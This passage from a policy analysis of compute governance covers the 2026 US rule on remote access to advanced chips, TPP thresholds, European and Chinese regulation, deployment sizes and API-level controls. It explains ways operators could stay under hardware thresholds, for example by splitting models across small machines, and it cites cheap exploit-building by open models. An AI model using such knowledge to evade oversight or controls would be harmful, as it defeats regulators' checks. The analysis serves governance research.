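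Ansari argues that the most sophisticated attacks do not scale, because even a state could not plausibly edit thousands of chips one by one. That difficulty protects controls on large training runs. It protects controls on small deployments much less, since one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips. A state could alter that many, and a well-funded group might too if it found a cheap enough method.

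Ansari therefore proposes aiming for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as the seals in nuclear inspections do, rather than unbreakable hardware. Such evidence is useful only if an inspector looks at it, and inspections can fail. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to convince inspectors that the real ones had never left. They recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works, and suggest using a powered-on chip's built-in key to verify its identity, a test that a replica could not pass.

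## What does the law now require of those who supply computing power?

American export controls place the most demanding legal duties on suppliers of computing power, and these duties depend more on who the customer is than on what its models do. On 19 November 2026, the United States brought into force a rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It requires a licence for data centres abroad to use chips subject to American export controls to provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other listed countries. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the government collects comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

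The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the rule. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading restrictions on chip sales by renting the chips in third countries. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is these documents' term for AI.) It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

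The background was a dispute inside the government. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China.

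### The threshold of 12 million TPP

A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives companies from listed countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". The list consists of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A customer counts as coming from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so the rule also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

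Total processing performance (TPP) is the export-control measure of a chip's capacity. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP.

The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the result is the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group, and the threshold therefore corresponds to

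12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

or 758 H100s. The National Law Review (2026) made similar conversions for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low threshold by the standards of AI training. At 30% utilisation, 758 H100s would take about 14 years to perform the 10^26 operations at which Heim and Egan wanted checks to begin. It is also low compared with earlier American policy. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. If 758 H100s draw power at the same rate as the Amazon cluster described earlier, they need about 1 megawatt. Because the threshold is fixed in TPP, fewer chips will be needed to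 reach it as chips improve, unless BIS raises it.

Because TPP measures capacity, it suits deployments better than a running total of operations does. A service with 800 H100s is over the threshold on its first day, and one with 64 never exceeds it. But TPP does not include memory speed. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 even though it reads its memory about 40% faster, so two deployments with equal TPP may produce quite different amounts of text.

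### Linked data centres and intermediaries

The rule counts the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single pool. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the link can be digital as well as physical. An operator therefore cannot avoid the licence requirement by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several of its own sites.

The law is less clear when the customer itself spreads the work across providers. If the operator in the earlier example rents 750 H100s from each of its four providers, each supplies 11,874,000 TPP, just under the threshold, and the four together supply about 47.5 million. The operator's software distributes prompts among the sites, which might make them "linked", but a provider that has no reason to know about the other three probably has no duty to seek a licence.

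The law firms also differ about whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS counts the access that companies from listed countries receive, which suggests a combined total. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing power provided to a single company. If BIS uses a combined total, ten Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each would take a data centre over the threshold, although none of them runs anything very large.

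For deployed models, the rule's most far-reaching part concerns intermediaries. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble extends the licence requirement to a data centre whose customer is from outside the listed countries, if that customer trains AI models for a company from a listed country, helps to train them, or provides such a company with models. On its face, this could include a customer that rents accelerators, runs an open-weight model and sells the answers to such a company through an API, though it is uncertain whether selling answers counts as providing a model.

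Suppose a Singaporean business rents 5,000 H100s in Japan for such a service. If Chinese companies account for 10% of its usage, they use the equivalent of 500 chips, which is below the threshold. At 20%, they use the equivalent of 1,000, which is above it. It is unclear from the law firms' accounts whether BIS would count only that share or all 5,000 chips. Either way, this hardware control would depend on records kept at the API.

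### What suppliers and data centres have to check

Export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. Under the new rule, an exporter that wants to show it had no such knowledge must obtain information about the foreign data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use until the exporter resolves the doubt.

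The National Law Review describes this requirement as due diligence two layers deep, because a chip seller has to know its customer's customers. The requirement also affects customers with no connection to China, since a data centre in Norway must check all of its customers to show that none is Chinese-owned.

The duties continue after the chips are installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in a foreign data centre can come under the control if the use of their capacity changes. BIS treats such a change as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs authorisation even though the chips have not moved. WilmerHale notes that this applies to an operator that had no part in importing them. It also applies to American companies' data centres abroad. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of these conditions,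 according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Cloud providers that share hardware among customers will find it difficult to comply. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that workloads may move between connected sites and that resellers may hide the final user. Katten advises data centres to track how much TPP each group of related customers receives, and to write contracts that let them audit, suspend or drop a customer that breaks the rule.

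### Existing customers, recommender systems and five more countries

A data centre that already supplied companies from listed countries above the threshold has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue supplying them. BIS will decide applications case by case. WilmerHale notes that the rule requires a licence for "significant" computing power without defining "significant" for this purpose, and that it does not identify the prohibition from which the licence would exempt the data centre.

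The rule exempts one type of AI system, the commercial recommender system, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or posts on a social network. A data centre may provide computing power without a licence if the customer uses it only for such a system, but the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text, images or any other new content does not qualify. Katten warns that the preamble seems to contradict the exception by allowing operators serving recommender systems to continue for only 90 days before they need a licence.

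This exception is the only part of the control on data centres that depends on what a workload does, so it raises the problem of workload classification again. Hardware readings might show that a customer had started training a language model on chips it had declared for recommendations. They would be much less useful for confirming that the customer used every chip *exclusively* for recommendations, as the exception requires. Data centres will probably rely on what customers tell them.

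A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries too high. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports monthly on what it has sent. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for each purchase. That may make chips easier to trace, but it also strengthens the companies that already dominate the cloud market.

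### Earlier American rules

The United States first tried to regulate cloud customers because of hacking. In January 2021, after Russian-linked hackers entered government networks in the SolarWinds attack, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Industry objections stalled the work. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, revived the effort and extended it to AI (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*).

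A rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to identify the beneficial owners. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a very large model, with details such as the start date and the expected amount of computing power. The government could have used "special measures" to make a provider close a malicious hacker's account or refuse to open one.

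Under the proposed rule, providers would have had to verify the identity of a foreign customer that only ran a model, but would not have had to report the deployment. The Commerce Department intended to finish the rule by the end of 2024 but does not appear to have done so, and Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025.

That same month, the outgoing administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, officially the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination, the quantity and the recipient's security. One exception would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models. The government announced in May 2025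 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it, including the control on weights.

For most of 2025 and 2026, Chinese companies could therefore apparently still rent computing power through the gap that Egan and Heim had identified. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the existing rules "arguably did not prevent" this.

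### Whether BIS has the authority

In earlier advice quoted by WilmerHale, BIS said that a company renting out computing power was not subject to the export regulations, because it did not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. The new rule rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has not changed in this respect.

Congress has also treated remote access as a gap in the law. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act to close it, telling colleagues that the existing controls on physical exports did not cover cloud access. The House passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently believing it needed the new power. A company challenging the rule in court would surely quote both the old advice and BIS's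 support for the bill.

The government can reasonably answer that most of the rule places conditions on chip exports according to how the recipient will use the chips, as export law has long allowed, and does not regulate the renting of computing power as such. A seller that ships 1,000 chips to a data centre, knowing they will serve a Chinese company, is exporting goods for a prohibited use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the rule as calling the control "a logical extension of existing controls".

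This answer is weaker for a data centre that imported its chips legally years ago and now accepts a new customer. No goods cross a border or change hands, so BIS has to rely on the idea that a change in use is a transfer. If a court rejected that idea, the controls on chips already installed would be legally vulnerable, though those on new shipments might survive.

BIS has also reinterpreted an older rule. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another listed country. BIS now says the rule has always covered chips in a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power, and it encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. As the law firms describe it, this reading has no minimum size, so a data centre with 100 accelerators could fall under it if a Chinese company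 rents 51 of them, even though 51 chips are far below the new threshold. The retroactive claim is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice, and a company that relied on that advice would have good grounds to resist a penalty.

### What the rule does for the oversight of deployed models

The November rule covers inference because it counts the computing power a customer can use, whatever the customer does with it. A provider does not have to distinguish training from inference, except perhaps to check a claimed recommender system, so the methods of disguising workloads that have been tested against classifiers make little difference. In this respect, the rule is simpler to apply than most schemes researchers have proposed.

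But nationality is a poor guide to whether a deployed model is dangerous. The rule covers a Chinese hospital group that rents 800 H100s in Thailand to schedule appointments, but not a European company that rents 8,000 in the same data centre for a service popular with fraudsters. It does not require anyone to test a model, monitor its outputs, report an accident or stop a service that is causing harm. It also allows a fraudster from a listed country to rent a few dozen chips, enough to run a large model.

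BIS could in principle consider the model's behaviour when deciding whether to grant a licence. It might require, as a condition of the licence, that the data centre report which models its customer runs, or be able to switch them off within an hour. The law firms mention no such conditions, and BIS's expertise is in keeping technology from military rivals, so judging whether a chatbot is safe would be new to it.

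The rule may be more useful for the records it creates. Foreign data centres that want more American chips now have a strong commercial reason to find out who owns their customers and how much capacity each one uses. Egan and Heim wanted this information for other purposes, but an investigator could also use it to trace an open-weight model running on rented hardware. The records will be less detailed for customers with no apparent link to a listed country, since a data centre can stop checking once it has ruled that link out. They will also be scattered among private companies, and exporters will give the government only what they need to prove their own compliance.

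### Rules in Europe, the American states and Asia

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, deals with the risks that the American rule leaves out, but places the duties on model developers rather than suppliers of computing power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The total includes work such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, but not the operations used to answer users after release. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

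The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, taking into account how many businesses and individuals use it. The size of a deployment can therefore matter under the Act, but it is measured in users rather than chips. The Act does not require a firm that only rents out accelerators to find out which models its customers run.

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer. A company that stores information for customers must provide a way to report illegal content, and can be liable if it knowingly leaves such content in place. This could help when a rented server hosts a website with illegal material. The Act probably would not apply to a firm whose chips generate harmful answers that the firm never stores or sees.

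China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public, including through an API. These companies must deal with illegal content, and some must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures place no comparable duty on a firm that only rents out accelerators.

In the American states, the shutdown duty in California's vetoed SB 1047 remains the closest attempt to regulate providers directly. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has announced a more modest measure, which would require data centres to disclose their GPU imports and power use. This would help the authorities find large concentrations of hardware, but not learn who was using it or for what.

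### Moving to another country's cloud

A rule on compute providers is less effective if customers can rent from providers it doesn't cover. Suppose the Netherlands required its data centres to stop unlicensed models. An operator could copy 100 gigabytes of model weights to a provider in another country within minutes, load them there and redirect its traffic. Users might notice slightly slower replies. Moving a large training run partway through would be much harder, because the company would have to find thousands of available accelerators in one place and move its training data as well.

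The American rule avoids much of this problem because it applies to controlled chips wherever they are. A Chinese company that moves its service from Malaysia to France is still using chips that need a licence. Few governments could copy this rule, because it depends on dominating the supply of chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands have some leverage through TSMC and ASML, but a country that just buys chips can regulate only those on its own territory.

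Even so, the American rule leaves Chinese companies several ways to get computing power. Most surprisingly, they could rent chips in the United States. According to the National Law Review, the new control does not apply to a chip installed in an American data centre, because nobody has exported it. The rule proposed in 2024 would at least have made American cloud companies identify such customers. A Chinese company could also use chips designed and made in China, or spread its work among small foreign providers that do not know about one another.

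A foreign data centre might also ignore the rule. BIS cannot switch off the centre's machines and may take months to learn what they are doing, so its main threat is to cut off future supplies. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or by placing companies on its blacklist, the Entity List. A data centre that plans to expand has much more to lose from this than one that already has all the chips it wants. Those existing chips may be good enough to serve open-weight models for years.

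The problem is different for the many countries that host little AI hardware. If a model running abroad harms people in Kenya, for example, the Kenyan authorities may have no data centre to inspect and no computing provider they can give orders to. They can regulate the company that offers the service to Kenyans, block its website or ask the country that hosts the hardware for help. Regulating the company or blocking its website would not stop a model that fraudsters run privately. To stop that, Kenya would depend on the host country's government, which may have no law that allows it to act.

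Countries with many data centres may still depend on foreign companies. Allison and Triolo estimated in 2024 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented cloud infrastructure. They expected American allies to worry about a system that let the US government order these companies to cut off an AI customer without explaining how it had decided. A group of French experts had already warned President Macron that the proposed reporting rule could expose trade secrets and reinforce American dominance.

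Allison and Triolo proposed instead that AI developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules. Cloud companies would only confirm that a customer had made its report. This would be more acceptable to countries that do not want American companies passing local firms' plans to Washington. It would also help countries with little hardware, if they could join. But Allison and Triolo had training runs in mind, which last for weeks or months. A deployed model can move to another country in an afternoon, so governments would have to exchange reports about it within hours.

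## How large must a deployment be before these controls reach it?

A model can do useful work on eight accelerators, which have about 1% of the capacity at which the American rule on remote access starts to apply. Consider a model with one trillion parameters. If its operator rounds every weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, the weights take up

10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB.

A standard server holds eight H100s with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in all. The model fits on one machine, with 140 GB left for the conversations in progress. Rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate, and one server cannot answer very many people at once.

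Open-weight models of roughly this size exist. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has about 743 billion parameters, so it needs about 372 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter.

Eight H100s running at 30% utilisation would take about 1,300 years to perform the 10^26 operations that Heim and Egan supported as a threshold. Of the American rules described earlier, only BIS's new reading of its 2023 rule, which has no minimum size, could cover a deployment this small, and only for customers from listed countries.

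### What 758 H100s can serve in a day

The American threshold corresponds to 758 H100s. The best public record of how much text such chips process in a day comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose figures the cloud company Atlas Cloud has republished. Over 24 hours at the end of February 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, using an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak speed but slower links between chips.

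226.75 × 8 = 1,814 chips

168 billion ÷ 1,814 ≈ 92.6 million tokens written per chip

92.6 million × 758 ≈ 70 billion tokens written

At the threshold of 758 chips, a service can produce 140 million answers of 500 tokens each per day, enough for 14 million people if the average user asks ten questions a day. If the model writes out long reasoning first and uses 5,000 tokens per question, the same chips can serve 1.4 million people. DeepSeek's own service used 1,814 chips, more than twice the threshold.

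LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open-source system, built outside DeepSeek, that ran on 96 H100s and nearly matched the throughput DeepSeek had reported for its own system.

A deployment's total output depends heavily on how quickly each user gets an answer. *InferenceX Articles*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that every operator faces this trade-off, because grouping more users' requests together raises total output but slows the response to each user. DeepSeek's users received only 20 to 22 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis measured the same R1 model at 50 tokens a second per user, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. At that speed, each H100 chip processed 74.2 tokens a second, compared with 1,376 in the most productive configuration (*Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*).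 The newer B300 processed 1,779 tokens a second at that speed and 15,868 in its most productive configuration (*Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*).

The table applies these rates to a deployment right at the threshold, which is 758 chips of the older type or 223 B300s.

| Chips | Basis for the estimate | Tokens per day, prompts and answers together |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H800s | DeepSeek's service, 20–22 tokens a second per user | 324 billion |
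| 758 H100s | SemiAnalysis, most productive configuration | 90 billion |
| 758 H100s | SemiAnalysis, 50 tokens a second per user | 4.9 billion |
| 223 B300s | SemiAnalysis, most productive configuration | 306 billion |
| 223 B300s | SemiAnalysis, 50 tokens a second per user | 34 billion |

DeepSeek's total overstates how much processing its chips did, because its system had already processed more than half of the prompt tokens and could fetch them from storage. Without those tokens, the first row would be 181 billion. Even with that correction, the same 758 chips might process anywhere from 5 billion to well over 100 billion tokens a day, depending on how their operator runs them.

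The B300 rows show that the threshold is an unreliable measure of how much inference a group of chips can do. At 50 tokens a second per user, 223 B300s do seven times as much work as 758 H100s, although the law treats the two groups as equal. Total processing performance leaves out memory and the links between chips, on which inference also depends. The same pattern appears across the industry. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates in its *Data Insights* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity worldwide grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

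A regulator who wanted to limit the size of deployments could use a better measure, such as Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which rates chips by memory and communication as well as arithmetic speed. Epoch AI published the index in November 2026 and lists it in *Our latest work*. No export rule uses a similar measure yet.

### Harms that need volume and harms that need one copy

Harms that come from a model's reach require hundreds of chips. A popular chatbot might give millions of people bad medical advice, or nudge voters over many long conversations. Mass surveillance also needs this scale. By DeepSeek's figures, 758 chips could process about 111 billion tokens of new text a day while also generating answers, which is equivalent to about a billion intercepted messages of 100 tokens each.

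Spam and phishing need little computing power. A million messages of 300 tokens each come to 300 million tokens. At DeepSeek's average rate, one eight-chip server writes about 740 million tokens a day, so it would finish in about ten hours. A single server cannot use all the methods that make a large cluster efficient, but even at a tenth of that rate it would finish in four days. A cap on computing capacity would have to be very low to stop such a campaign, and the sender would probably run out of working email accounts before running short of chips.

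Other harms require only one successful output from a model. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own costs, $1,000 rents an eight-chip server for about two and a half days. To the provider, this would look like a small customer running inference for a few days.

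Attackers already use open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) cites the security firm Dream's finding that open-source AI agents were used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. There is little sign yet of wider damage to the public. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. This is only partly reassuring, because a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on governments and companies.

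### How fast the floor is falling

The amount of hardware a dangerous deployment needs depends on how good the freely available models are and how many chips they need to run. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had grown slightly, from about three months in October 2025.

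For hacking, the lag seems to be a little longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on 70 short tasks and in simulated company networks. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier in the networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack alone. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up in this field. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar figure for GLM-5.3.

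Open models can be only a short time behind closed ones and still be much less capable. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its result cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, released in August, was about as capable as closed models were early in the year, before those jumps.

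In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one high-end gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from six to twelve months earlier. In July 2025, for example, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 75% for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. At 4 bits per weight, LG's model takes up only 16 GB of memory.

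Epoch AI cautions that developers may tune small models to particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. Its comparison also relies mainly on tests of question answering and chat. Long agent tasks are harder to run on a gaming card, because the record of what the agent has read and done must fit in memory alongside the model's weights. The finding is more than a year old, and a new comparison on agent tasks would be more useful for setting policy than an update of the old one.

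Efficiency gains reduce the computing power needed to build and run a model of a given capability. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability, so more organisations can produce such a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark result falls five to ten times a year for frontier models, and Epoch AI gives a range of 9 to 900 times, depending on the level of performance. In AISI's cyber tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek's open V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, while Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, cost $12.50. Prices are an imperfect guide to hardware use, since competition among sellers can lower them even if the number of chips used stays the same.

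Suppose a service needs 758 chips today, and better software and smaller models cut the requirement to a third every year. It would need 253 chips after one year, 84 after two and 28 after three. A fixed threshold would miss a deployment it had once covered, although the service had become no safer. Lowering the threshold each year would keep the service covered but would also bring in many more ordinary customers.

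### Splitting a model among small machines

An operator who wants to stay below every threshold can put a complete copy of a model on each of many small machines. Together, 95 eight-chip servers with 95 different owners have as much raw capacity as one 758-chip data centre. The servers would do less work in total, because each could group only its own users' requests.

If no single machine has enough memory for the model, the operator can split one copy across several machines by layer. A language model passes each token through a long series of layers, so the first machine can calculate the first few and send the result to the second, which calculates the next few. Twenty gaming cards with 32 GB each have 640 GB in total, the same as the eight-chip server. Each machine sends little data to the next, only 16 kilobytes per token if the model represents a token as 8,000 two-byte numbers.

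Delay is the main difficulty. Suppose that each transfer over a home internet connection takes 30 milliseconds. With twenty transfers, including the return to the first machine, one token takes

20 × 0.03 seconds = 0.6 seconds,

before counting any arithmetic. A 500-token answer would take five minutes, and an agent that had to write a million tokens in sequence would need a week. The chain is also fragile. If each machine is available 99% of the time, all twenty are available only about 82% of the time. The cards can work on other conversations while they wait, so this arrangement could suit bulk jobs that nobody is waiting for, such as drafting messages overnight. It suits a chatbot or a fast-moving attack badly.

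The efficient systems described above, by contrast, depend on fast connections between chips. LMSYS spread its model over 96 chips, with each layer divided into many specialised sub-networks, or experts, on different chips. Several experts process each token in every layer, so the chips constantly exchange data over a fast local network. Agents add to the need for good connections because they send the model almost the same long text at every step. SemiAnalysis explains that an efficient operator stores the processed version and either moves it quickly between machines or sends each conversation back to the machine that holds it.

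Only two setups have clearly worked: a large model inside one data centre and a smaller model on one gaming card. Someone who wants to avoid data centres altogether will therefore probably accept a weaker model that fits on each machine. This gives up perhaps a year of progress, on Epoch AI's estimate, but no compute provider can see the deployment.

### Will the strongest uses stay in large data centres?

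There is a good argument that hardware will remain a useful control. Reasoning models improve their answers by writing out long chains of thought, and agents improve theirs by trying an approach, checking the result and trying again. An operator can also run many attempts in parallel and keep the best. All three methods use more computing power for inference. If the most capable AI is the one that uses the most computing power per task, its users will need large data centres, regardless of what people can run at home.

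Experiments in 2026 support the first part of this argument. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the safety research firm Lyptus. With a budget of two million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, it succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours.

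Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI also found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. When capacity is scarce, data centre owners decide who gets the most computing power per task. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, so a few governments could in principle supervise most of it.

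The same trend undermines thresholds based on training. According to Ansari's summary, Pistillo and Villalobos identify four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under such a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an already trained model, or use more inference than would normally be economical, which requires no further training. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise require 10^26 training operations requires only 10^24, because extra inference makes up the difference. The smaller model would escape the European Union's presumption of systemic risk.

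How often people use a model determines whether a control on deployment would catch what the training threshold missed. If every answer takes a hundred times as much inference, a service that could give 140 million answers a day on 758 chips can give only 1.4 million on the same chips. A company serving a mass market would need far more hardware, and a provider would notice. But someone who needs the capability only a few times, such as a scientist with one hard problem or an attacker with one target, can pay for a few expensive answers without renting a data centre.

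The writers Ansari reviews draw different conclusions from this. Ansari wants to keep training thresholds as a first filter and add separate controls on inference. Hooker regards the thresholds as short-sighted because the link between training compute and risk is unstable. Alexander argues that efficient open-weight models have made control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete, since deployments no longer have to pass through them. Gomes thinks that restricting open models without also governing hardware would only move the risk elsewhere. Much of the disagreement is about how much computing power a dangerous task takes, which people can measure.

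### How much computing power does a dangerous task take?

AISI's simulated networks give the best public indication of how large a deployment hacking requires. One of them requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At advertised prices, an attempt using all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

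Those are small amounts of computing power. DeepSeek's chips each processed about 428 million tokens a day, counting prompts already in storage, so 100 million tokens is roughly a quarter of one chip's daily work. The 758 chips at the American threshold could handle more than 3,000 such runs a day. The figures would differ for other models, but a single run would still be far below the threshold even if the model needed a hundred times as much computing power.

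More tokens also did not always help. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the necessary hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. This mildly supports the view that the best closed models keep an advantage that extra inference cannot easily make up for. The owners of these models do run them in large data centres, but those owners already control access through the API, so controls on hardware add less.

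Groups of agents use more computing power, though perhaps less than their numbers suggest. About 1,200 agents were present in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. If each wrote 20 tokens a second continuously, they would produce about 2 billion tokens a day. At DeepSeek's average rate per chip, that would take about 22 chips. OpenAI's models may need much more hardware than DeepSeek's, and agents reread long records that ordinary users do not have. Even if those differences multiplied the requirement by ten, the group would need fewer than 250 chips.

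A customer can also complete a large task with few chips by taking longer. A server with eight chips that runs for 30 days supplies 240 chip-days, as much as 758 chips supply in under eight hours. A limit on how much hardware a customer holds at once will miss a task run slowly in this way. A limit on total use would catch it only if set low enough to include any small business that keeps one server running all month. Controls based on size therefore work best against projects that need a great deal of inference quickly, such as searching most of the world's important software for flaws before defenders can repair them.

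Such projects may well become more important. If agents' use of computing power kept doubling every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. One of AISI's 100-million-token runs, scaled up by that much, would occupy 758 chips for more than a day. No budget could sustain that growth for long, but even a much slower increase would bring the most ambitious uses within reach of a provider's controls.

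Dangerous capabilities might not stay confined to large deployments. Suppose one first appears in a system that needs 758 chips, and the number of chips required then falls by a factor of five to ten each year, the rate at which *The Price of Progress* found prices falling. The same capability would fit on an eight-chip server after two to three years. The real interval would probably be longer, because competition and better chips account for part of the fall in prices. During that time, a provider could identify the few customers able to use the capability, and defenders could prepare for everyone else to get it.

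## Which problems does each layer catch, computing power or the API?

Controls at the API work best when an AI company follows the rules but one of its customers is harmful. Controls on computing power are most useful when the company itself breaks the rules, or when someone downloads a model's weights and runs them without involving an AI company.

### How an API operator controls a request

An API operator receives each prompt as readable text and sends back the answer, so it can apply controls at several points in between. Ansari describes them in detail, using the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as it stood in May 2026.

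An API request includes a key that links it to a customer's account. The operator checks that the account is within its limits, and a filter may check the prompt before it reaches the model. A second filter may check the answer and block it or cut it off partway through. If the model is working as an agent and generates a command to run a program or edit a file, the operator can check the command against a list of permitted actions or confine it to an isolated environment. The operator then records how many tokens the request used and may keep the text for later investigation.

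The operator has much more exact information than a compute provider. All four companies count the tokens in each prompt and answer, and separately count the tokens a model uses for reasoning and those it retrieves from storage.

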